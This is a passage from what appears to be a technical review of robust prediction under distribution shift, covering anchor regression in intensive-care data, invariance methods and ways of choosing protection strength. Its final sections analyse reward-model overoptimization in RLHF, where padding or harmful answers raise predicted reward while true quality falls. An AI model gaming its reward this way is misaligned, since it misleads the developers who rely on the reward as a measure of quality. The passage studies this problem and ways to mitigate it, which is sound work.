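For shifts of up to $\sqrt5$, the best coefficient is 9/7, and the $\gamma$ that produces it is $\gamma = 5 - 4.5\lambda$. Without a ridge penalty the best $\gamma$ is 5, and with $\lambda = 8/9$ it is 1, because the ridge penalty alone then shrinks the coefficient to 9/7. But if the confounder's direct effect on the target has the opposite sign, the solution is $\gamma = 5 + 2.5\lambda$, because ridge now moves the coefficient the wrong way and a larger $\gamma$ is needed to offset it. In the intensive care data, the product of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ stayed roughly constant. Neither formula gives that pattern, and Londschien and colleagues know of no theory that predicts it.

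They found no such clear interaction in the boosted models when they varied the depth and number of trees. The number of trees barely affected how performance depended on $\gamma$, which suggests that the anchor penalty has most of its effect in the early trees.

### Anchors that break the rules

For their main results, Londschien and colleagues used the database's identity as the anchor. They also tried adding the year and type of admission, the ward and the type of insurance, and in separate tests used each patient's identity or diagnosis codes.

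Diagnosis codes clearly violate the theory's requirement that nothing else in the model influence the anchor. Staff usually assign the codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient. Even so, every anchor tested allowed some improvement in linear predictions of lactate for SICdb, NWICU and the children's hospital. The results for boosted trees were similar but noisier.

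This is encouraging for analysts who have no ideal anchor, but it does not show that any variable can serve as one. Two of the six core databases contain no diagnosis codes, and the other four use different numbers of them, so the codes may work partly because they indicate which database a patient comes from.

### Three regimes as local data accumulate

Once a hospital has outcomes for some of its own patients, it can refit the external model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues penalize departures from the external coefficients:

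$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{local}} (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \beta - \beta_{\text{external}}\rVert^2.$$

With one input of variance 1 and $n$ local patients, the solution is approximately

$$\beta = \frac{n\,\beta_{\text{local}} + \alpha\,\beta_{\text{external}}}{n + \alpha}.$$

The external model thus has the same weight as $\alpha$ local patients, and its influence fades as $n$ grows. For boosted trees, the method keeps each tree's splits and replaces each leaf value with a weighted average of the old value and one fitted to local patients. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. This takes less data than growing new trees because the external data have already determined the splits.

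Local data also make it easier to choose $\gamma$. The researchers used cross-validation on the local patients to select it together with either $\alpha$ or the weight on the old leaf values.

The best strategy depends on how many local patients there are:

- With very few, it is best to use the external model unchanged, because refitting adds more noise than information.
- With more, it is best to refit the external model.
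- With a great many, it is best to ignore the external data and train only on local patients.

For five of the six core databases, the external data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and the task. They stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. They were worth less for Salzburg and the three very different databases. For the children's hospital, they were worth only about 100 local patients when predicting lactate or creatinine.

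The upper end of these ranges is uncertain because few databases are large enough to reach it. The table shows how many patients were available for each task before the researchers set aside 15 percent for testing.

| Task | Smallest core database | Largest core database | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory failure | 8,032 | 30,149 | 10,341 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13,572 | 115,994 | 5,472 |
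| Lactate | 9,169 | 36,132 | 10,794 |
| Creatinine | 8,946 | 97,458 | 5,053 |

Where the data ran out, Londschien and colleagues extended the learning curves by extrapolation.

Most hospitals will never have enough patients to ignore external data. The 207 hospitals in eICU contributed 188,257 stays over two years, or about 455 per hospital per year. At that rate, an average hospital needs more than three years to collect 1,500 patients and 22 years to collect 10,000. Its practice will have changed by then, so its earliest patients will also come from a shifted distribution.

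Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on patients admitted to the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2010 and tested them on patients admitted there in later years. On patients from 2017 to 2019, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on those years. Among 100 new patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the old model would miss roughly one more case than it had in 2008 to 2010.

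### Invariance methods against pooling

Guo and colleagues then tested whether invariance methods could prevent such losses. They trained on data from 2008 to 2016, treating each three-year period as an environment, and tested on data from 2017 to 2019. The methods included IRM, group DRO and several that make the network's internal representations similar across periods. None was consistently more robust than pooling the periods. The AUROC differed by at most 0.05 in either direction, and usually by much less. When the researchers tuned the invariance penalties on held-out patients, they generally got values too small to affect training much, but larger values did not help either.

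Some methods also received up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from the final period, again without a clear benefit. These methods only make old and new inputs look alike, which does not help if the same inputs now go with different outcomes. Adding patients from later years to the training data helped more. Training on all years up to 2016 raised the AUROC by as much as 0.049 over training on the first period alone.

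Rockenschaub and colleagues obtained a similar result across hospitals, using 334,812 stays from four databases. AUROC fell by as much as 0.21 when a model was applied to a new database. They then trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, comparing pooling with five methods designed for new environments. The table gives the AUROC for acute kidney injury with four of the six methods. CORAL is one of the methods that align the network's internal representations.

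| Method | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |

VREx had both the largest gain and some of the largest losses, and a hospital could not have known in advance which it would get. Across the three outcomes and four databases, group DRO was the only method that never did significantly worse than pooling, and it did significantly better in two of 12 comparisons. The researchers used a lenient threshold for significance (p below 0.1), so one or two such results could be due to chance.

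Two differences help explain why Londschien and colleagues found a benefit where these studies did not. They trained on five or six databases instead of three, which reveals more directions of shift. At moderate $\gamma$, their penalty is also milder than that of VREx, which penalizes all differences in error between hospitals, including those that arise because one hospital's patients are harder to predict.

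The choice of measure may matter too. The anchor penalty targets a hospital's average error, which the AUROC does not measure, since adding the same amount to every prediction in a hospital leaves the AUROC unchanged. But this can't be the whole explanation, because anchor boosting also improved the precision-recall measure, which depends only on how a model ranks patients.

The gains from anchor regression are small. An improvement of 1 percent would be hard to detect in the data of Rockenschaub and colleagues, where standard errors were often between 0.002 and 0.009. The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Strong invariance penalties did not reliably help, while moderate protection helped a little in some hospitals.

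### Selecting causal predictors

A hospital could instead use medical knowledge to decide which features to trust. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) screened 1,761 articles for methods that help clinical models work in new populations. They included 18 papers, a minority of which used causal knowledge.

The papers on causal predictor selection recommend two different sets of features, the outcome's direct causes and its Markov blanket. The Markov blanket is the smallest set that makes all other features redundant for prediction. It contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects.

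These recommendations conflict over the features that vary with hospital practice. If early sepsis leads a doctor to order a culture, the order is an effect of the outcome, so the Markov blanket can include it while the set of direct causes excludes it. The Markov blanket is better if ordering rules stay the same, but it doesn't protect accuracy if they change.

Ploddi and colleagues note that using only causes suits prognosis, where doctors predict an outcome from its risk factors, but not diagnosis, where they infer a disease from its symptoms. Sepsis warnings involve both. A fever or rapid heartbeat may be an effect of an infection already under way, and a model that excluded such signs would be much less useful.

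The evidence for either approach is thin. The paper that recommended direct causes assumes a correct causal diagram with no hidden variables, and its simulations mainly tested models on the same population used to develop them. Another paper tested both the Markov blanket and a set of direct causes and effects on the Boston data, but nobody knows the true Markov blanket for those data. Ploddi and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to compare these methods on simulated and real data with different kinds of shift.

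### Adding more hospitals

The main alternative to a special training method is more varied data. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that training on several pooled databases usually worked about as well as training on the single best database for the new hospital. This is useful because nobody knows beforehand which database is best. They suggest that, with enough hospitals in the training data, at least one will resemble almost any new hospital. However, the pooled models often overestimated risk and needed local recalibration.

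*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further by training one large model on many harmonized databases. According to Londschien and colleagues, it performed as well in a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients, similar to their own results with much simpler models. The foundation model study found a square-root law, in which quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If the same law held for the anchor methods, their best gains, which doubled the equivalent number of local patients, would be about as large as the gain from quadrupling the external data. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it shows why a small gain from a penalty can be worthwhile when new databases are hard to obtain.

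A large external model and local refitting also work well together. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a model trained on pooled records and then adjusted to a separate database to predict deaths. It did better than models trained only on the labelled local data, particularly with fewer than 5,000 examples. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and similarly found external data useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable. In that study, simple models also transferred more reliably than complex ones, which tended to overfit local patterns.

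Local refitting also has drawbacks. Three Dutch hospitals each use their own version of a model that predicts which patients will die or return to intensive care after discharge. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes this kind of local implementation as slow and expensive, and warns that it may be difficult for hospitals with few patients.

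## Choosing how much protection to buy

A hospital with no outcome data of its own must choose the protection strength in advance. Londschien and colleagues' selection procedure set it too low for the most unusual hospitals. The running example shows the consequences of such a mistake.

### What a wrong guess costs

Let $\tau^2$ be the mean squared shift at deployment. The training shifts have a mean square of 1, so the best setting is $\gamma = \tau^2$. It gives the lowest achievable error,

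$$5 - \frac{4}{\tau^2+2}.$$

The causal coefficient has an error of 5, so full invariance costs $4/(\tau^2+2)$ more than necessary.

| Mean squared shift, $\tau^2$ | Best coefficient | Lowest error | Extra error of full invariance | Extra error of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 4.82 | 0.18 | 7.29 |

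Someone who sets $\gamma$ when the true mean square is $\tau^2$ has an extra error of

$$\frac{4(\tau^2-\gamma)^2}{(\gamma+2)^2(\tau^2+2)}.$$

| Setting chosen | True $\tau^2 = 0$ | True $\tau^2 = 1$ | True $\tau^2 = 5$ | True $\tau^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 0 | 0.33 | 3.57 | 18.18 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 0.22 | 0 | 1.02 | 7.29 |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.02 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.83 |
| $\gamma = 20$ | 1.65 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0 |
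| $\gamma \to \infty$ | 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Overestimating the shift never adds more than 2 to the error, while the extra error from underestimating it has no limit. With $\gamma = 1$, for example, the extra error eventually grows by about 0.44 for each unit of $\tau^2$. But overestimating is worse when the shift is small. When $\tau^2 = 5$, a guess four times too high adds 0.27 to the error and one four times too low adds 0.76. When $\tau^2 = 1$, the same mistakes add 0.33 and 0.15. They add equal amounts at $\tau^2 = 2$.

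The limit of 2 also assumes that the shift acts on $X$. If the shift acts on the hidden confounder instead, raising $\gamma$ makes the predictor more sensitive to it, and the penalty for overprotection can grow without limit too.

A deployer who is unsure of $\tau^2$ can minimize the average error by setting $\gamma$ to the expected value of $\tau^2$, with no added safety margin. This works because the error at any fixed $\gamma$ is linear in $\tau^2$. If $\tau^2$ is 1 with 90 percent probability and 41 with 10 percent, the best setting is $\gamma = 5$. Compared with $\gamma = 1$, this raises the error by 0.44 when $\tau^2 = 1$ and lowers it by about 14 when $\tau^2 = 41$.

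### Estimating the size of future shifts

The simplest rule is to set $\gamma$ from prior knowledge of how future shifts compare with past ones. This rule assumes that the new shift is in a direction seen in training and that no other penalty shrinks the coefficients.

Leaving out one environment at a time instead sets $\gamma$ by how much the training environments differ from one another. If the $k$ environments are random draws from one population, the expected squared distance between one of them and the average of the rest is $k/(k-2)$ times the expected variance among the rest. The procedure should therefore select a $\gamma$ of about 1.5 with six environments and close to 1 with many. It can't work with the two hospitals in the running example, because training on a single hospital leaves no differences for $\gamma$ to act on.

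### Reading γ as a share of environments

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ as a quantile when the inputs, target and anchor are jointly normal. A predictor's error in an environment is then a constant plus the square of its average residual there. Across environments, the average residual is normal with mean zero and variance $E[(P_AR)^2]$, so its square is this variance times the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If $\gamma$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution, the anchor regression objective equals the level that the predictor's error stays below in a fraction $\alpha$ of environments.

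| Share of environments covered | 50% | 68% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.45 | 1 | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |

Pooling thus minimizes the 68th percentile of error across environments. If the anchor in the running example is normal with variance 1, setting $\gamma = 3.84$ keeps the error below 4.32 in 95 percent of hospitals, compared with 4.93 for pooling and 5 for the causal coefficient. But the average error rises from 3.67 under pooling to 3.98.

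Bühlmann suggests using this relationship to choose $\gamma$ when the anchor is continuous and there are no separate environments to leave out. The analyst picks a quantile, such as 95 percent, and finds the $\gamma$ that gives the lowest error at that quantile.

The percentages describe environments like those in training and assume a normal distribution. In the original running example, every training shift has size 1, so $\gamma = 1$ covers all of them. If a few environments have very large shifts, as in the data that Londschien designed CVaR anchor regression for, covering them can take a much larger $\gamma$ than the table gives. In the Washington bicycle data, the best $\gamma$ was fairly close to the theoretical value for the 90th percentile of daily error (about 2, compared with 2.71) but far from the theoretical value for the 5th percentile (about 0.35, compared with 0.004).

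### Asking for a probability of success

Quantile risk minimization applies the same idea without assuming a linear model or normal data. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and deployment environments are random draws from the same population of environments. The user chooses a probability $\alpha$, and the method looks for the predictor $f$ with the smallest error $t$ such that

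$$\Pr\big(\text{error of } f \text{ in a random environment} \le t\big) \ge \alpha.$$

The method minimizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the error across environments, which is the median error at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the worst-case error at $\alpha = 1$. It estimates this quantile by fitting a smooth distribution to the errors in the training environments. If that distribution is normal, the objective is the mean error plus 1.64 standard deviations for $\alpha = 0.95$, or 2.33 for $\alpha = 0.99$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the standard deviation dominates the objective, so the method favors predictors with equal errors across environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, it then recovers the causal predictor.

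The stated probability $\alpha$ is only accurate with many environments. For a predictor fixed in advance, the chance that a new environment has a larger error than all of $m$ earlier ones is $1/(m+1)$, so it takes 19 environments for the largest observed error to be a 95 percent bound. With fewer, the bound depends on the shape of the fitted distribution, and $\alpha$ mainly sets how cautious the predictor is.

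The best real test was to identify animal species in camera-trap photographs, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table shows the loss across test cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
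| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

As intended, the 0.9 setting did best at the 90th percentile and the 0.99 setting did best on the worst camera. Protection also lowered the average loss, which it shouldn't do if the test cameras resemble the training cameras. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be harder, or that 48 are too few to be representative.

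A second test, on a molecular dataset with 44,930 training groups, showed the expected tradeoff. Moving from pooling to $\alpha = 0.99$ raised the average loss from 0.051 to 0.053 and cut the worst group's loss from 16.04 to 7.16. The groups contained fewer than four molecules on average, so the worst loss may reflect a few unusual molecules more than a distribution shift. The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on this dataset match those for the camera traps exactly, presumably because of a copying error, so only the comparison with pooling is informative.

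### Letting a statistical test decide

Jakobsen and Peters (2022) use a hypothesis test to set the penalty in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*. If the anchor is a valid instrument, the causal predictor's residual is uncorrelated with the anchor. PULSE (the p-uncorrelated least squares estimator) uses the coefficients that predict best on the training data among those for which a test does not reject zero correlation. This is the same as raising $\gamma$ from 1 until the test's p-value reaches a chosen level, such as 5 percent. If no coefficients pass, the method returns a warning that the model may be wrong.

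The resulting $\gamma$ depends on the sample size but not on the shift expected at deployment. In the running example, suppose the sample averages match their theoretical values and the analyst applies a standard 5 percent test. With fewer than about 28 patients, the test does not reject the pooled coefficient, so $\gamma$ stays at 1. It rises to about 3.3 with 100 patients, 13 with 1,000 and 44 with 10,000.

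That suits the estimator's purpose, which is to estimate the causal coefficient with less random error than two-stage least squares. Jakobsen and Peters prove that it converges to the causal coefficient when the anchor identifies it, and in their simulations its estimates vary less, particularly when the instrument is weak. The estimator is a poor way to choose $\gamma$ for protection against a shift of known size, because it gives too little protection with small samples and too much with large ones.

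### Knowing only the size or only the direction

A deployer may know roughly how far conditions will shift but not in which direction, or know the direction but not the size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares how two general methods use such partial knowledge. Both methods measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance $d$, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

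Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions within a radius $r$ of the training data. Robust satisficing instead sets an acceptable loss, $\epsilon$ above the lowest achievable training loss. It then chooses the decision with the smallest $k$ such that, under any distribution, the expected loss exceeds that level by at most $k$ times the distribution's distance from the training data.

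Li and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much worse each method does at deployment than the best possible decision there. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the robustness setting, the bounds are:

| Method | Sensitivity to the shift | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | $Ld$ | 0 |
| DRO | $L\max(d-r,\,0)$ | $\Lambda(r)$ |
| Robust satisficing | $kd$ | $\epsilon$ |

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, and $k$ is never larger than $L$. $\Lambda(r)$ is the most the loss of the best training decision can rise within distance $r$. So DRO removes the first $r$ units of the shift, while robust satisficing reduces the harm from every unit.

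If the deployer knows only the size of the shift, they can set $r = d$ in DRO, which removes the sensitivity term. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set the acceptable loss to the pooled decision's worst loss within distance $d$. Both methods then give up nearly the same performance for protection, but the bound for robust satisficing still includes the term $kd$, so DRO has the better bound.

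If the deployer knows only the direction of the shift, both methods must use a guess of its size. DRO sets its radius to the guess but still guards against every direction, so it gives up at least as much accuracy for protection as robust satisficing does, apart from sampling error. Robust satisficing has the better bound if the guess is at most $1 - k/L$ times the true size (half the true size when $k = L/2$). If the guess is at least as large as the true shift, DRO has no sensitivity term but gives up more accuracy for protection, and the theory does not establish which method has the better bound.

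These results rank methods by their guarantees, but the methods' actual losses can rank differently. In an example that Li and colleagues work out by hand, DRO with any radius below 1 makes the same decision as pooling, although the two bounds have different terms.

They also ran simulations of a retailer who must stock two products before seeing demand. An unsold unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Across 500 random shift directions, with the size of the shift known, robust satisficing generally did worse than both DRO and pooling. DRO reduced losses a lot when demand rose for the second product but could increase them when demand rose for the first. The retailer can stock only 105 units against an average demand of 100, so stocking more of one product soon means stocking less of the other.

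With the direction of the shift known, protection again helped mainly when demand for the second product rose. In those cases, robust satisficing could do better than DRO if the guessed size of the shift was far too small, and DRO did better if the guess was too large.

In another simulation, with ten stores and rising demand, overestimating was not always the safer mistake. Emergency orders cost 30 per unit. When ordinary stock cost 5, an overestimate made the DRO order so large that its total cost was well above that of pooling. When stock cost 20, overestimating increased the order less, and DRO eventually did better than robust satisficing.

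### Shifts with no particular direction

All the rules so far treat a shift as a movement in some direction. Jeong and Rothenhäusler proposed a different model in *Calibrated inference* (2022), in which many small random changes make each part of the population slightly more or less common. Both the inputs and their relationship with the target then change. For any quantity $f$, the difference between its averages in two datasets of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ is approximately normal, with variance

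$$\mathrm{Var}(f)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\delta^2\right).$$

The number $\delta^2$ is the strength of the shift and is the same for every $f$. With 1,000 patients in each dataset, sampling contributes 0.002 to the bracket. If $\delta^2$ is 0.006, the variance is four times what sampling alone would produce, and collecting more patients cannot reduce the bracket below 0.006.

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) contrasts random, dense shifts with sparse ones, which change some mechanisms and leave the rest intact. Invariance methods rely on sparse shifts because under dense ones no feature is stable. The random changes also average out, so with enough data the pooled predictor has the lowest average error of any fixed predictor. When data are limited, the extra variance from these changes is a reason to use somewhat more ordinary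 shrinkage.

An analyst can check which model fits by comparing many summary statistics between two datasets and dividing each difference by its sampling error, as *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) does. Under the random model, these scaled differences should look normally distributed with a variance above 1, and the excess over 1 gives an estimate of $\delta^2$. If most differences are small and a few are huge, the shift is probably sparse, and it makes more sense to protect against changes in those few directions. Real shifts may combine both kinds, and *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) models them as a fixed change multiplied by a random one.

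### Worst case, average or regret

Even a deployer who knows the possible shifts has to decide what to minimize. In anchor regression, minimizing average error requires a $\gamma$ based on the mean square of future shifts, while minimizing worst-case error requires one based on the largest shift.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a third goal, which is to minimize the largest regret across environments. A predictor's regret in an environment is its error minus the lowest error that any available predictor could achieve there. Using regret avoids giving priority to an environment merely because its outcomes are hard to predict.

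In one example, a quantity is always 0.1 in the first environment and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. Predicting 0.3 gives mean squared errors of 0.04 in the first environment and 0.29 in the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimizing the worst-case error means choosing 0.6, which lowers the error by 0.03 in the second environment but raises it by 0.21 in the first. Minimizing the maximum regret means choosing 0.3, because its error is never more than 0.03 above that of the other prediction.

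Minimax regret can also select a poor predictor. In another of their examples, one predictor has errors of 0.5 and 0.9 in two environments, and a second has errors of, say, 0.51 and 0.4. A third has errors of 0 and 1, which makes every other predictor's regret in the first environment large. Minimax regret selects the first predictor because its error in the first environment is 0.01 lower than the second's, although its error in the other environment is 0.5 higher. Regret also does not remove every effect of noise. Londschien points out that noise in the inputs affects some predictors more than others, so subtracting a fixed benchmark does not cancel it.

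The three goals can call for very different settings. Suppose a deployer of the running example knows only that $\tau^2$ lies between 0 and some limit $T$. Minimizing worst-case error gives $\gamma = T$. Minimizing average error gives $\gamma = T/2$ if all values are equally likely. The formula for the cost of a wrong guess is also the regret, measured against the best coefficient for each $\tau^2$, and its largest value is always at one end of the range. Making the two ends equal gives

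$$\gamma = \sqrt{2T+4} - 2.$$

For $T = 20$ the results are:

| Goal | $\gamma$ | Error if $\tau^2 = 0$ | Error if $\tau^2 = 20$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 20 | 4.65 | 4.82 | 1.65 |
| Average error | 10 | 4.39 | 4.94 | 1.39 |
| Regret | 4.6 | 3.98 | 5.79 | 0.98 |

Minimizing average error is the right goal when one organization deploys a model at many sites and good results at some can offset bad results at others. This requires a credible estimate of the mean squared shift, which rare large shifts can dominate. A regulator who wants nearly every hospital to meet a standard should use a quantile of the error instead.

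Worst-case error is appropriate when a single failure would do irreparable harm, or when someone may choose the shift deliberately, like the insurer's customers who pick a car colour to lower their premium. But it requires a defensible upper limit on the size of the shift. If the limit is only a guess, that guess determines the result, and a very high limit leads to nearly full invariance.

Minimizing regret suits a deployer who knows only a wide range for the shift and thinks there may be none. It also helps when environments differ in how predictable their outcomes are. It is a poor choice when the error must stay below a fixed level. In the table, its error reaches 5.79 under the largest shift, above the 5 that the causal coefficient guarantees.

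## Reward models and learned goals under deployment shift

In most of the earlier examples, the deployer had to guess how far conditions would shift. The insurance example was an exception, because customers changed their cars' colours in response to the predictor itself. AI developers deliberately create this kind of shift. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This second step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs.

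A reward model $r$ learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

so a difference of 1 in score corresponds to a 73 percent chance of preference. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely.

Answer length helps predict preference because fuller answers tend to be longer, but a policy can also lengthen an answer by padding it. Length is therefore informative but unstable, and some of the information it carries is worth keeping.

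### How optimization creates the shift

Developers often limit how far the policy may move from its starting behaviour. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the old one and grows as the two differ more. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

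A small example shows what the limit does. Let an answer's length be $L = D + P$, where $D$ is useful detail and $P$ is padding, each measured from its average. Under the starting policy, $D$ and $P$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. True quality is $D - P^2/4$, so a little padding does hardly any harm, but a lot of padding is harmful. If the reward model's only input is length, its best linear prediction of quality has slope 1/2.

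Optimization then raises the averages of $D$ and $P$ by the same amount $s$, and the KL divergence is $K = s^2$. The predicted reward rises by $\sqrt K$, while true quality changes by $\sqrt K - K/4$.

| KL divergence, $K$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in predicted reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain in true quality | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |

The developer can't choose how padding affects quality but can partly control the size of the shift by choosing $K$. The best choice here is $K = 4$. A smaller $K$ loses at most 1 unit of quality, while the loss from a larger $K$ can grow without bound. A reward model that had to ignore length completely could not rank these answers, so in this example full invariance is worse than bounded optimization for any $K$ below 16.

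The best limit is hard to find because the training data contain little information about it. Under the starting policy, longer answers are better on average until $L$ reaches 4, and only about one answer in 430 is longer than that. At $K = 4$, the average answer has $L = 4$. The calculation also assumes that detail and padding are equally easy to add. If padding is easier, quality peaks sooner.

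### Evidence on limiting optimization

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the developer limits this divergence by choosing $N$.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies best-of-$N$ selection to harmful prompts. It compares an ordinary reward model with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial training pairs, and with Crome, the paper's own method. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

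| $N$ | KL divergence | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

More selection led to more harmful answers with all three reward models. With the ordinary model, limiting $N$ to 4 instead of 32 would have prevented 6 points of the 9-point increase. However, refusals of harmless prompts were more common at $N = 4$ (7.0 percent) than at $N = 32$ (5.8 percent). Both trends suggest that the reward models tend to score answers above refusals. Crome at $N = 32$ allowed about as many harmful answers as the ordinary model at $N = 16$, so in this case a more robust reward model offset the effect of roughly one doubling of $N$.

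Full reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained a mathematical language model against several reward models and checked its final answers. With an ordinary reward model, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 85.5 percent on the GSM8K school problems, but fell from 53.3 to 50.1 percent on the harder MATH problems and from 54.5 to 50.3 percent on GSM-Hard. With InfoRM, a reward model that compresses its internal representation to filter out irrelevant information, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell from 66.9 to 48.0 percent. Much of that fall may be due to formatting, since the policy increasingly left out the marked final answer that the scoring required.

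True accuracy declined during training with every reward model except the researchers' own, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the damage. The experiment compared reward models and did not test different strengths of a KL limit. Together, the two studies show that more optimization can do more harm, but it is an inference that a particular KL limit would give the best result in full training.

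### Rubrics and neutral pairs

A developer can also try to train the reward model itself to ignore unstable features. Crome does this by adding two kinds of artificial training pairs, and it doesn't require anyone to list the unstable features in advance. For the first kind, a separate language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, Crome attaches an unrelated question to a pair of answers and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward.

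For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in score and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss is smallest when $\Delta = 0$.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. With a 9-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell slightly, from 74.6 percent with ordinary training to 74.0 with Crome. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of test cases while preserving their meaning, Crome raised accuracy from 60.0 to 72.7 percent, compared with 64.7 for RRM. The theory leads one to expect this trade, and on these figures the loss was small compared with the gain.

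Some of the gain depends on the model that writes the pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters, but the drop suggests that the generating model's knowledge matters too.

Crome can in principle separate detail from padding. If a rewrite makes an answer clearer and longer, the reward model learns to prefer it for the original question but to give the same difference no value when the question is unrelated. The tests don't show directly whether the model learned this distinction, because reWordBench measures whether a model ignores irrelevant changes, not whether it still uses the information that length carries. The supporting theorem doesn't settle this either, because it assumes that changing a relevant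 quality never changes an irrelevant one, whereas adding detail makes an answer longer.

### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang, Yang and colleagues, is designed to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. It converts the language model's representation of an answer into two sets of numbers and computes the reward from only one of them. A second predictor uses the other set to predict people's preferences, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. Other terms in the training objective limit how much information each set holds and require the two sets together to reconstruct the original representation.

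Average accuracy on ordinary test data rose from 67.9 to 70.1 percent for mathematics and from 70.6 to 72.3 percent for dialogue. The exception was MATH, where accuracy fell from 60.2 to 58.4 percent. On data from other sources, average accuracy rose from 83.0 to 85.6 percent for mathematics and from 59.7 to 62.3 percent for dialogue.

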